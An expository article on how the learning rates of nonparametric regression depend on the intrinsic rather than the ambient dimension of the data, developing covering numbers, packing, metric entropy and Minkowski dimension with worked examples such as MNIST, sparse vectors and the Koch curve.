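# Covering numbers and the intrinsic dimension of data: how learning rates can be free of the ambient dimension

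## Why many input coordinates should make learning slow

Classical theory ties the number of examples a predictor needs to the number of coordinates in each input. A photograph has at least one coordinate per pixel, so by this theory a predictor would need far more examples than any dataset could contain, yet computers learn to predict from photographs quite well. A popular explanation is that real photographs occupy a very thin part of the space of all pixel grids. Statisticians can measure the size of that part by its covering number, which is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain it. On this account, few balls are needed, and the speed of learning depends on the size of that part rather than on the pixel count.

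### The regression problem

A learner receives $n$ independent pairs $(X_1, Y_1), \dots, (X_n, Y_n)$, all from the same probability distribution. Each input $X$ is a list of $D$ numbers between 0 and 1, so it is a point in the cube $[0,1]^D$, and each output $Y$ is a single number. $D$ is the *ambient dimension*. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so for them $D = 784$. The pairs obey

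$$Y = f_0(X) + \xi,$$

where $f_0$ is a fixed function that the learner does not know, the *target function*, and $\xi$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. From the pairs the learner builds a function $\hat f$, the *predictor*.

The *test error* of a predictor is its expected squared error on a new pair from the same distribution. It splits into two terms, an identity that Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk (2005), in *Optimal global rates of convergence for nonparametric regression with unbounded data*, take as their starting point:

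$$\mathbb{E}\big(\hat f(X) - Y\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big(f_0(X) - Y\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big(\hat f(X) - f_0(X)\big)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the noise variance, which no predictor can reduce. The second is the gap between the learned predictor and the target, averaged over new inputs. Theorems about the speed of learning give bounds on this gap, and "the error" below means this gap unless stated otherwise.

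The *training error* is the average squared error on the learner's $n$ pairs. The learner can compute it, but a low value proves little. A predictor that memorises the $n$ pairs and returns zero everywhere else has zero training error (if no input occurs twice) but is useless on new inputs.

Some assumption has to connect the inputs in the sample with those outside it, because the target might vary between the sample points in a way that the sample does not reveal. Nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the outputs of the closest stored inputs, reaches zero error in the limit for every distribution in which $Y^2$ has a finite mean, as the statistician Charles Stone proved in 1977. But convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Kohler and colleagues cite results of Cover and of Devroye showing that no method can have a nontrivial guarantee on its speed of convergence that holds for all distributions.

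### Smoothness and rates

The usual remedy is to assume that the target is smooth. A function $f$ is *Lipschitz* if there is a constant $L$ with

$$|f(x) - f(z)| \le L\,\|x - z\| \quad \text{for all } x, z,$$

so that nearby inputs have nearby outputs. *Hölder* smoothness extends this to a sliding scale. Write $\beta = k + \gamma$, with $k$ a whole number (possibly zero) and $0 < \gamma \le 1$. A function has smoothness $\beta$ if its partial derivatives of order $k$ exist and differ between $x$ and $z$ by at most $L\|x - z\|^\gamma$. At $\beta = 1$ this is the Lipschitz condition again. At $\beta = 2$ the first derivatives are themselves Lipschitz, and at $\beta = 1/2$ the function may have cusps as sharp as that of a square root at zero. The larger $\beta$ is, the more a handful of values in one neighbourhood reveals about the rest of that neighbourhood.

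With such a class fixed, one can ask how fast the error falls as $n$ grows. The answers usually take the form $C n^{-r}$. The power $n^{-r}$ is the *rate*, and $C$ is the *prefactor*, which does not change with $n$ but may depend on everything else. On a plot with logarithmic axes the bound is a straight line, $r$ gives its slope and $C$ its height. Statisticians also call this the *learning rate*; *Learning with High-Dimensional Data*, for instance, uses the term this way. People who train neural networks use the same two words for the size of the steps an optimiser takes. That is an unrelated quantity, and "learning rate" never means it here. (Bach (2026), in *Adaptivity in Machine Learning*, avoids the clash by writing "step-size" for the optimiser's number.)

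A rate for one method could reflect a clumsy method. To find out how hard the problem itself is, statisticians study the *minimax* error,

$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{f_0}\ \mathbb{E}\big(\hat f(X) - f_0(X)\big)^2,$$

where the supremum runs over all targets in the class and the infimum over all methods of turning $n$ pairs into a predictor. The learner commits to a method, an adversary then picks the worst target for it, and the minimax rate is the speed at which the best method's worst case improves.

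Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found this rate. For targets of smoothness $\beta$ on $D$ coordinates, the squared error falls as

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta + D)}$$

and no faster. (The theorem covers the unsquared error, with exponent $\beta/(2\beta+D)$, and derivatives of the target as well.) The conditions include one that matters a great deal later: the inputs have a probability density on the cube, and the density lies everywhere between two positive constants. Inputs therefore turn up in every part of the cube, and no part gets much more than its share. Under these conditions a method that fits a polynomial to the data in a small neighbourhood of each point attains the rate. Kohler and colleagues add that Stone proved both halves in probability and not for the expected error. For the expected error, the lower bound follows and the matching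 upper bound holds at least for $\beta \le 1$.

### Where the $D$ comes from

A simple method shows why the number of coordinates enters the exponent. Cut the cube into small cubical cells of side $h$, and let the predictor return, in each cell, the average of the outputs observed there. There are $h^{-D}$ cells. Two things go wrong. The target is not constant inside a cell, and for a Lipschitz target this costs a squared error of order $h^2$. And each average contains leftover noise, because only about $n h^D$ of the inputs land in any one cell, which costs about $\sigma^2 / (n h^D)$. Up to constants, then,

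$$\text{error} \;\approx\; h^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{h^{-D}}{n},$$

where the second term is just the noise variance times the number of cells, divided by the number of examples. Small cells help the first term and hurt the second. The two balance at $h$ of order $n^{-1/(2+D)}$, and the error is then of order $n^{-2/(2+D)}$, which is Stone's rate at $\beta = 1$. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression (and Classification)*, carry out much the same balancing for nearest neighbours and arrive at the same exponent.

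Even a cleverer method needs data from essentially every cell, because a Lipschitz function can have a small bump or a small dent in each cell, regardless of what it does in the others. The number of cells is exponential in $D$. The formal version of this argument counts how many such functions can be distinguished using the data. With 784 coordinates, halving the side of the cells multiplies their number by $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$.

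Richard Bellman named this kind of exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality* in the 1950s. Tibshirani and Wasserman illustrate it by asking how large $n$ must be to bring $n^{-2/(2+D)}$ below 0.1. It must exceed $10^{(2+D)/2}$, which is a hundred examples for two coordinates and a million for ten.

More smoothness weakens the curse, since the exponent depends only on the ratio of $\beta$ to $D$. But a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ requires $\beta = D/2$, which for MNIST means a target with bounded derivatives up to roughly the 392nd order. Even much milder smoothness is hard to use. A method that takes advantage of $\beta = 3$ would typically fit a quadratic in each neighbourhood, and a quadratic in 784 variables has 308,505 coefficients, while the MNIST training set has 60,000 images. Tibshirani and Wasserman give this rapid growth in the number of parameters as the reason local polynomials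 become awkward in several dimensions. For targets with only first derivatives, Bach describes the rate of one standard kernel method as "very slow, but unavoidable".

### What it costs to halve the error

Take $\beta = 1$ and suppose that the error is exactly $C n^{-2/(2+D)}$. To halve it, the learner needs a larger sample of size $m$ with

$$\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{2/(2+D)} = 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m}{n} = 2^{(2+D)/2}.$$

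| Dimension in the exponent | Factor by which the sample must grow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 64 |
| 13 | about 180 |
| 784 | about $2 \times 10^{118}$ |

The last row uses MNIST's pixel count as the dimension. If that number determined the learning rate, nobody would ever have seen a predictor improve with more such images. I included the row for 13 because *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) reports 13.12 as the lowest of its three estimates of the dimension of the set in which MNIST images lie. If the rate depends on 13 instead, going from about 330 images to the full 60,000 would halve the error, which is a large increase in data but one that people do manage in practice.

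The prefactor $C$ cancels in this calculation, so we can't tell from the factor of 180 how large the error was to start with. Two problems can have the same exponent and still need very different amounts of data.

The $10^{118}$ also has a limited meaning, because Stone's rate describes the worst target in the class, in the limit of large $n$. *Learning with High-Dimensional Data* objects to the common inference that an algorithm suffers from the curse if its exponent vanishes as the dimension grows, because that inference relies on asymptotics. For example, *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (November 2026) gives an algorithm that learns any Lipschitz function of Gaussian inputs (each coordinate an independent bell curve), and at any fixed accuracy its sample size is only polynomial in the number of coordinates. This is consistent with Stone's result, since for fixed $D$ the number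 of examples must still grow at the minimax rate as the required accuracy tightens. Scaling is part of the explanation. Two typical Gaussian inputs lie about $\sqrt{2D}$ apart, yet the values of a function with Lipschitz constant 1 have a variance of at most 1 however large $D$ is, so the function is much flatter relative to the spread of its inputs than a Lipschitz function on a small cube could be. The curse therefore concerns how slowly further data improves the result, and it does not rule out learning something in many dimensions.

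But people don't observe this slow improvement on image data, and Nakada and Imaizumi call the bound that depends on $D$ "quite loose" as a description of how deep networks perform.

### The proposed way out

The lower bound in Stone's theorem requires inputs that spread over the whole cube, so it does not cover inputs confined to a thin subset. In an earlier paper about estimating the target at a single point, *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, Stone (1980) remarked that if the input density grows to infinity at that point, the usual limit on the rate probably fails and a learner could do better. Inputs on a thin subset are an extreme case of such crowding, since they have no density on the cube at all. For $\beta \le 1$, Kohler and colleagues note that suitable partitioning and kernel methods attain the classical rate, which depends on $D$, for any distribution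 of inputs on the cube. Inputs on a thin subset therefore still allow at least this rate, and possibly a faster one.

A trivial case shows that a faster rate must sometimes be possible. If we append 771 zeros to every input of a problem with 13 coordinates, $D$ becomes 784, but the distances between inputs don't change and the problem is no harder. MNIST is a little like this, since the corner pixels of its images are almost always black. In a less trivial case, all inputs lie on one smooth curve winding through the 784-dimensional cube. A single number gives the position along the curve, a Lipschitz target is a Lipschitz function of that number, and a learning method given the curve could reach the one-dimensional rate $n^{-2/3}$.

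The error is an average over new inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it is "measured only where the distribution places mass" (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*). A predictor may be wildly wrong on pixel grids that look like television static without increasing its error, because such inputs never occur. In the calculation with cells, only the cells that contain inputs matter. If the inputs lie in a set that needs about $h^{-d}$ cells of side $h$, with $d$ much smaller than $D$, then $h^{-d}$ replaces $h^{-D}$ in the noise term, and the same balancing gives $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. For general smoothness $\beta$, one would hope for $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. The number $d$ is an *intrinsic dimension* of the data. The ambient dimension $D$ no longer appears in the exponent, though it may still appear in the prefactor.

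This assumption restricts the inputs. Jiao and colleagues also describe approaches that restrict the target instead, for example to functions that depend on only a few directions in the input space. The inputs may then fill the whole cube. A fast learning curve on real data is not enough to show which kind of structure is responsible.

This theory uses balls to cover two kinds of sets, which are easy to confuse. When the set consists of inputs, each ball contains points of the cube, such as images that differ in few pixels. Balls can also cover a set of functions, with each ball containing all the predictors within a certain distance of a central one. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) uses this second kind of cover to estimate the size of the class of all Lipschitz functions, where the distance between two functions is their root-mean-square difference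 over random inputs. Many error bounds use both kinds of cover in a single proof. Below, $\varepsilon$ is a radius among inputs and $\eta$ is a radius among functions.

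## Covering numbers and metric entropy

The same definition of a cover applies to sets of images and sets of functions, because it requires only a distance. Let $A$ be a subset of a normed space, a vector space where each vector $x$ has a length $\|x\|$ and the distance between two points $x$ and $z$ is $\|x - z\|$. The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a centre $c$ is the set of points at distance at most $\varepsilon$ from $c$. An *ε-net* of $A$ is a set of centres whose balls of radius $\varepsilon$ together cover $A$. The *covering number* $N(\varepsilon, A)$ is the size of the smallest ε-net, or infinity if no finite one exists.

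The covering number depends on the norm. The Euclidean norm of a list of $D$ numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the maximum norm is the largest of their absolute values. Two images are within 0.1 of each other in the maximum norm if no pixel differs by more than 0.1, whereas in the Euclidean norm small differences in many pixels add up. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in the maximum norm is a cube of side $2\varepsilon$, so the cells of side $h$ in the averaging method are balls of radius $h/2$. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (Nagler and Langer, 2026) covers sets of inputs in the maximum norm, while *High-Dimensional Probability* (Vershynin, 2025) mostly uses the Euclidean norm.

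Authors also differ on where the centres may lie. Vershynin requires them to be points of $A$, but the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lets them lie anywhere in the surrounding space. Here $N(\varepsilon, A)$ allows any centres, and $N_{\text{in}}(\varepsilon, A)$ is the count with centres in $A$. For the two-point set $\{0, 1\}$ and radius 1/2, a single ball around 1/2 is enough, but with centres in the set we need two. The difference never amounts to more than a factor of two in the radius:

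$$N(\varepsilon, A) \le N_{\text{in}}(\varepsilon, A) \le N(\varepsilon/2, A).$$

The left inequality is immediate. For the right one, we take a smallest cover by balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$. Each ball contains a point of $A$, because otherwise we could drop it. If we move the ball's centre to that point and double its radius, the new ball contains the old one by the triangle inequality.

### Packing

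An upper bound on a covering number only takes one example of a cover. A lower bound has to rule out every smaller cover, and for this one uses packings. The *packing number* $M(\varepsilon, A)$ is the largest number of points of $A$ that are pairwise more than $\varepsilon$ apart. It satisfies

$$M(2\varepsilon, A) \le N(\varepsilon, A) \le N_{\text{in}}(\varepsilon, A) \le M(\varepsilon, A).$$

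For the inequality on the left, take any points of $A$ that are pairwise more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Two points in the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$ are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so each ball contains at most one of these points, and a cover needs at least as many balls as there are points. For the inequality on the right, take a largest collection of points of $A$ that are pairwise more than $\varepsilon$ apart. If some point of $A$ were more than $\varepsilon$ from all of them, adding it would give a larger collection, which is a contradiction. Hence every point of $A$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the collection, which is therefore an ε-net with centres in $A$.

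On the interval $[0,1]$, the points 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are pairwise more than 0.2 apart, so four balls of radius 0.1 can't cover the interval, but five can. At most ten points of the interval can be pairwise more than 0.1 apart, so the chain of inequalities is $5 \le 5 \le 5 \le 10$.

Vershynin turns the proof into an algorithm. It starts with any point of $A$ and repeatedly adds another point of $A$ that is farther than $\varepsilon$ from every point already chosen, until no such point remains. The resulting net may be larger than necessary, but it has at most $M(\varepsilon, A)$ points and therefore at most $N(\varepsilon/2, A)$.

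A factor-of-two uncertainty in the radius does no harm to a learning rate because it changes the prefactor but not the exponent. *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* gives coding theory as an example of a field that needs more precision, and there packing is the harder problem. For spheres of growing dimension, the chapter gives the exact exponential rate at which covering numbers grow, but only upper and lower bounds for packing numbers. Picking separated points in any order until no more fit gives the lower bound.

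### Metric entropy

The *metric entropy* of $A$ at radius $\varepsilon$ is $\log N(\varepsilon, A)$, with the natural logarithm unless stated otherwise. In base 2, rounded up, it is the number of bits needed to report a point of $A$ to within $\varepsilon$. The sender can number the centres of a smallest ε-net and send the number of a centre within $\varepsilon$ of the point. Fewer bits can't be enough, because $b$ bits allow at most $2^b$ messages, the receiver turns each message into one point, and these points must form an ε-net, so $2^b \ge N(\varepsilon, A)$.

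According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Andrei Kolmogorov defined the quantity in 1956 under the name ε-entropy, with ideas from information theory in mind. He wanted to know whether functions of three or more variables are compositions of functions of fewer variables, a question close to Hilbert's thirteenth problem. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959), in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*, presented what they and several other Soviet mathematicians had found since 1954. The ε-capacity is the logarithm of the packing number. Statisticians took the method from this work. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Epsilon Entropy and Totally Bounded Sets*, a chapter of a textbook on pattern recognition, credit Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov for this way of measuring the size of a class of functions.

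The term "metric entropy" has no settled meaning. *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* uses it for the covering number itself, without a logarithm, and some other texts use it for the largest number of separated points. A bound "proportional to the metric entropy" can therefore be exponentially better or worse than a reader expects, depending on the definition used.

### Rules for combining covers

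Covers of complicated sets usually come from covers of simpler ones. If $A \subset B$, every cover of $B$ also covers $A$, so $N(\varepsilon, A) \le N(\varepsilon, B)$. This is the main reason to allow centres outside the set, since the inequality can fail when centres must lie inside it. For example, one ball of radius 1/2 covers the interval $[0,1]$, but its subset $\{0,1\}$ then needs two. For inside centres, Vershynin instead halves the radius for $B$, which gives $N_{\text{in}}(\varepsilon, A) \le N_{\text{in}}(\varepsilon/2, B)$.

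For a union, put the two covers together:

$$N(\varepsilon, A \cup B) \le N(\varepsilon, A) + N(\varepsilon, B).$$

If the images of each of the ten digits lie in a set that needs at most $m$ balls, all the images together need at most $10m$, so the metric entropy goes up by at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. If every point of a set $A$ lies within $\delta$ of some point of a set $B$, we can also turn a cover of $B$ into a cover of $A$ by increasing each ball's radius by $\delta$, so $N(\varepsilon + \delta, A) \le N(\varepsilon, B)$.

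The product $A \times B$ consists of all pairs with one entry from $A$ and the other from $B$. In the maximum norm, the product of two balls of radius $\varepsilon$ is again a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Covering numbers therefore multiply, at worst, and metric entropies add:

$$N(\varepsilon, A \times B) \le N(\varepsilon, A)\, N(\varepsilon, B).$$

Packings give a lower bound. Two different pairs of packing points are more than $\varepsilon$ apart in at least one entry, so $M(\varepsilon, A \times B) \ge M(\varepsilon, A)\,M(\varepsilon, B)$. In the Euclidean norm, the product of two balls of radius $\varepsilon$ fits in a ball of radius $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ but in no smaller one, so the product cover has radius $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$.

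Now let $g$ be a map on $A$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, so that it stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$. If $c$ is a centre in $A$ and $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of it, then $g(x)$ is within $L\varepsilon$ of $g(c)$. Hence

$$N(L\varepsilon, g(A)) \le N_{\text{in}}(\varepsilon, A).$$

(The centres have to lie in $A$ because $g$ may not be defined elsewhere.) This rule already covers the curve winding through the 784-dimensional cube. A curve of length $\ell$ is the image of $[0,1]$ under a map with Lipschitz constant $\ell$, and the interval needs $\lceil 1/(2\varepsilon) \rceil$ balls, where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up. Writing $r = \ell\varepsilon$ for the radius on the curve, we need at most $\lceil \ell/(2r) \rceil$ balls. A curve of length 100 needs at most 500 balls of radius 0.1, however many coordinates the surrounding space has. (When a covering number grows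 like $(1/\varepsilon)^d$, the exponent $d$ is the set's Minkowski dimension, which is 1 here.)

Changing the norm is less innocent. The Euclidean norm is at least the maximum norm and at most $\sqrt D$ times as large. A Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$ therefore lies inside the maximum-norm ball with the same centre and radius, and it contains the maximum-norm ball of radius $\varepsilon/\sqrt D$. With subscripts for the norms,

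$$N_\infty(\varepsilon, A) \le N_2(\varepsilon, A) \le N_\infty(\varepsilon/\sqrt{D}, A).$$

MNIST images have $D = 784$ coordinates, so $\sqrt D = 28$. If covering a set takes about $(1/\varepsilon)^{13}$ balls in the maximum norm, this inequality allows up to $28^{13} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{18}$ times as many in the Euclidean norm. The exponent is still 13, but the prefactor in the bound grows by a factor that depends on $D$.

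### The cube and the ball

For the unit cube in the maximum norm, the covering number has an exact formula:

$$N_\infty(\varepsilon, [0,1]^D) = k^D, \qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \right\rceil.$$

Cutting each side of the cube into $k$ equal intervals gives a grid of $k^D$ cells. Each interval has length $1/k \le 2\varepsilon$, so each cell fits into one ball, and $k^D$ balls cover the cube. For the lower bound, the case $k = 1$ is trivial. If $k > 1$, we place $k$ equally spaced points on each side, including both ends. Their spacing is $1/(k-1)$, which exceeds $2\varepsilon$ because $k - 1 < 1/(2\varepsilon)$. The resulting grid has $k^D$ points, any two of which differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ in some coordinate. It is therefore a packing at distance $2\varepsilon$, and by the packing inequality any cover needs at least $k^D$ balls.

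| $D$ | Balls at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Metric entropy | Balls at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Metric entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 3.2 | 2,500 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 16.1 | about $10^{17}$ | 39.1 |
| 784 | about $10^{548}$ | 1,262 | about $10^{1332}$ | 3,067 |

The Euclidean unit ball $B$ has no such formula, but comparing volumes gives a close estimate. Scaling a $D$-dimensional body by $\varepsilon$ multiplies its volume by $\varepsilon^D$. If $N$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover $B$, their total volume $N\varepsilon^D\,\mathrm{vol}(B)$ is at least $\mathrm{vol}(B)$, so $N \ge (1/\varepsilon)^D$.

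For the upper bound, take $M = M(\varepsilon, B)$ points of $B$ that are pairwise more than $\varepsilon$ apart and put a ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around each. These small balls don't meet, and they all lie inside the ball of radius $1 + \varepsilon/2$. Comparing volumes gives $M(\varepsilon/2)^D \le (1 + \varepsilon/2)^D$. Since $N \le M$, we get

$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^D \le N_2(\varepsilon, B) \le \left(1 + \frac2\varepsilon\right)^D.$$

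The volume of $B$ cancels, so the proof doesn't require its value and works for the unit ball of any norm on $\mathbb{R}^D$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the two bounds are $10^D$ and $21^D$. For $D = 10$ they differ by a factor of about 1,700, but the corresponding bounds on metric entropy, $2.30D$ and $3.04D$, are quite close.

The lower bound extends to any set $A$ that has a volume, since covering $A$ takes at least $\mathrm{vol}(A)/\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon B)$ balls. For a curve or a surface inside a high-dimensional cube, the volume is zero, so the bound is trivial. Vershynin points out that such sets still have covering numbers, which is why covering numbers can measure thin sets of data that volume can't.

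Nets of this size are impossible to store unless $D$ is small. But Vershynin also describes a net that needs no storage. It consists of the points inside the ball on a grid of spacing $\varepsilon/\sqrt D$. Rounding each coordinate of a point towards zero moves the point by less than $\varepsilon$ and keeps it inside the ball, so a computer can find a suitable centre immediately. This net has at most $e^D$ times as many points as the upper bound above.

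### The number and its logarithm

A region's covering number thus grows exponentially with $D$, while its metric entropy grows linearly. In the last row of the table, reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of balls by about $10^{784}$ but the entropy by only 2.4.

Some error bounds grow with the covering number and others with its logarithm. The bound for the averaging method grows with the covering number itself, because the method needs examples in every cell, and no dataset has $10^{548}$ examples. A bound that divides the logarithm by the sample size would be $1{,}262/60{,}000$, or about 0.02, for the MNIST training set. When a bound depends on the logarithm, a bounded region of 784-dimensional space is already small enough to keep the bound low, even if the data don't lie on a lower-dimensional set within it.

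A common example is the set of parameter vectors of a neural network with a fixed architecture. Jiao and colleagues note that if every parameter may take any value between $-b$ and $b$, these vectors fill a cube with one dimension per parameter. With $P$ parameters, covering the cube takes $\lceil b/\varepsilon \rceil^P$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ in the maximum norm. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 88,701 parameters. For $b = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the number of balls has 177,403 digits, but the metric entropy is about 408,000, which is within the range of real sample sizes. If small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the function, the Lipschitz rule converts the cover of the cube into a cover of the set of functions.

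In the Euclidean norm, the diagonal of the unit cube has length $\sqrt D$, and the cube's metric entropy at a fixed radius is of order $D \log D$ rather than linear in $D$. For $D = 784$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the change-of-norm rule bounds the entropy above by about 3,900, and a comparison of volumes bounds it below by about 3,300. In the maximum norm, the entropy was 1,262. The extra logarithm rarely matters compared with the difference between $D$ and an exponential in $D$.

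### Infinite dimensions

Sets of functions usually lie in infinite-dimensional spaces, where a bounded set can have infinite covering numbers. One example is the unit ball in the space of infinite sequences $x = (x_1, x_2, \dots)$ whose squared terms have a finite sum, with the Euclidean norm. The centres of any finitely many balls of radius $\varepsilon < 1$ span a finite-dimensional space, so some vector $u$ of length 1 is perpendicular to all of them. By Pythagoras, the distance from $u$ to each centre $c$ is $\sqrt{1 + \|c\|^2} \ge 1$, so none of the balls contains $u$. The covering number of the unit ball is therefore infinite at every radius below 1, and is 1 at radius 1.

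The volume argument also works in norms that have no notion of perpendicular. The unit ball of an infinite-dimensional space contains a $D$-dimensional unit ball for every $D$. By the volume and packing inequalities, that smaller ball contains at least $(1/(2\varepsilon))^D$ points pairwise more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can contain at most one of these points, so a cover of the whole unit ball at radius $\varepsilon$ needs at least $(1/(2\varepsilon))^D$ balls for every $D$. If $\varepsilon < 1/2$, this bound grows without limit as $D$ increases, so no finite cover exists.

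A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. In a complete space (one without missing limit points), a set has finite covering numbers at all radii exactly when its closure is compact. Vershynin suggests thinking of the covering number as a quantitative measure of compactness.

For an example, keep only the sequences with

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty k^2 x_k^2 \le 1.$$

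If $x_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th frequency in a function, this condition limits the function's average squared slope, up to a constant. The entries after the $m$-th must now have a combined length of at most $1/(m+1)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, take $m = 19$. Replacing all later entries by zero moves a sequence by at most 0.05 and leaves a point of the 19-dimensional unit ball, which we can cover with at most $41^{19}$ balls of radius 0.05. By the rule for nearby sets, the same number of balls of radius 0.1 covers the whole set, so its metric entropy is at most $19 \log 41 \approx 71$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, we keep 199 entries and the bound is about 1,193. The bound grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon$ because a smaller radius requires keeping more entries, whereas in a fixed dimension the entropy grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

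Some classes of predictors have infinite metric entropy. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) study one in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, the class of two-layer networks that satisfy a stability condition for gradient descent with a given step size. Its entropy is infinite when the distance between two functions is their largest difference over the whole input region, because the condition hardly restricts the functions near the outer edge of the data. Their proof controls the complexity of the functions only in the central part of the region, and bounds the contribution of the rest by the probability that an input lands there.

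## Manifolds, fractals and other low-dimensional sets

In an infinite-dimensional space, covering numbers can grow faster than any power of $1/\varepsilon$. Inputs with $D$ coordinates lie in a cube whose covering number grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^D$, so their own covering number grows no faster than that. If they occupy only a thin part of the cube, the exponent may be smaller than $D$. This exponent is the set's Minkowski dimension.

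### A limit and a bound at every scale

For a bounded set $A$, the upper Minkowski dimension is

$$\dim_M A = \limsup_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\log N(\varepsilon, A)}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

Nakada and Imaizumi use an equivalent definition, the infimum of the exponents $d^*$ for which $N(\varepsilon, A)\,\varepsilon^{d^*}$ tends to zero. The dimension doesn't depend on the norm or on whether the centres lie in $A$, because changing either only changes the radius by a bounded factor, which has no effect in the limit.

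The limit also ignores the size of a finite set, which can matter a lot. Any finite set has dimension 0, because its covering number stops growing once the balls are small enough to separate its points. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each stored as one of 256 grey levels, so the set of all possible images in that format is finite and has dimension 0. But it has $256^{784} \approx 10^{1888}$ members, so no sample is large enough for the limit to be relevant.

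An error bound for a finite sample therefore needs a stronger assumption, namely

$$N(\varepsilon, A) \le C\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^d \quad \text{for all } 0 < \varepsilon \le 1.$$

This implies that the dimension is at most $d$. Conversely, if the dimension is strictly below $d$, some finite $C$ exists, but it may be very large. If the dimension equals $d$, there may be no such $C$. For example, the spiral given in polar coordinates by $r = 1/\theta$ has dimension 1 but infinite length, and its covering number grows like $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

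The smallest possible $C$ is the supremum of $N(\varepsilon, A)\,\varepsilon^d$ over these radii. In Nakada and Imaizumi's theorem on how well deep networks approximate smooth functions, $d$ is strictly larger than the dimension of the support, and this supremum is a factor in the required network size. Each example below therefore needs both an exponent and a constant.

### Circles, subspaces and sparse vectors

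In the Euclidean norm, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ centred on a unit circle covers an arc of length $4\arcsin(\varepsilon/2)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is 0.2001, and the circumference is 31.4 times as long, so we need 32 balls to cover the circle. Moving the centres off the circle doesn't reduce this number, because a ball of radius 0.1 can't contain two points more than 0.2 apart and so covers an arc of length at most $2\arcsin(0.1) = 0.2003$. The number is also the same in any ambient dimension $D \geq 2$, because a ball in $\mathbb{R}^D$ meets the plane of the circle in a disc of the same radius or less. For small $\varepsilon$ the count is about $\pi/\varepsilon$, so the circle has dimension 1.

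The vectors of length at most 1 in a $d$-dimensional linear subspace of $\mathbb{R}^D$ form a copy of the $d$-dimensional unit ball, so their covering number lies between $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ and $(1 + 2/\varepsilon)^d$. (Allowing centres outside the subspace does not reduce this number, because moving such a centre to the nearest point of the subspace does not increase its distance to any point there.) For $d = 13$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bounds are $10^{13}$ and about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$, whether $D$ is 14 or 784.

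The number of coordinates comes back if we don't fix the subspace in advance. A vector is *$s$-sparse* if at most $s$ of its coordinates are non-zero, like an image that is black except for at most $s$ pixels. There are $\binom{D}{s}$ ways to choose the positions, and each choice gives an $s$-dimensional subspace. By the rule for unions, the $s$-sparse vectors of length at most 1 satisfy

$$N(\varepsilon) \le \binom{D}{s}\left(1 + \frac2\varepsilon\right)^s \le \left(\frac{eD}{s}\right)^s\left(1 + \frac2\varepsilon\right)^s.$$

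The dimension is $s$, since the combinatorial factor doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. But for $D = 784$ and $s = 13$ that factor is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, and doubling $D$ multiplies it by about $2^{13}$. At small radii the covering number itself includes this factor, because the subspaces meet only in sets of lower dimension and few balls can cover parts of more than one subspace.

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the choice of positions raises the bound on metric entropy from 40 to 104, still far below the metric entropy of the full 784-dimensional ball, which is at least 1,805.

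### The Koch curve

None of this requires the set to be smooth. The Koch curve, for example, is built from a segment of length 1 by replacing its middle third with the other two sides of an equilateral triangle, then repeating this on every resulting segment forever. The curve consists of four copies of itself, each a third of the size. One ball of radius 1/2 covers the whole curve, so four balls of radius 1/6 cover it, and in general $4^k$ balls of radius $3^{-k}/2$ cover it.

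For a lower bound, look at the $4^k + 1$ corners and endpoints after $k$ steps, which all lie on the curve. They are also points of a triangular grid with spacing $3^{-k}$, so no two are closer than that. By the packing inequality, any radius below $3^{-k}/2$ requires at least $4^k + 1$ balls. Dividing the radius by three thus multiplies the count by four, and the dimension is

$$\frac{\log 4}{\log 3} \approx 1.26.$$

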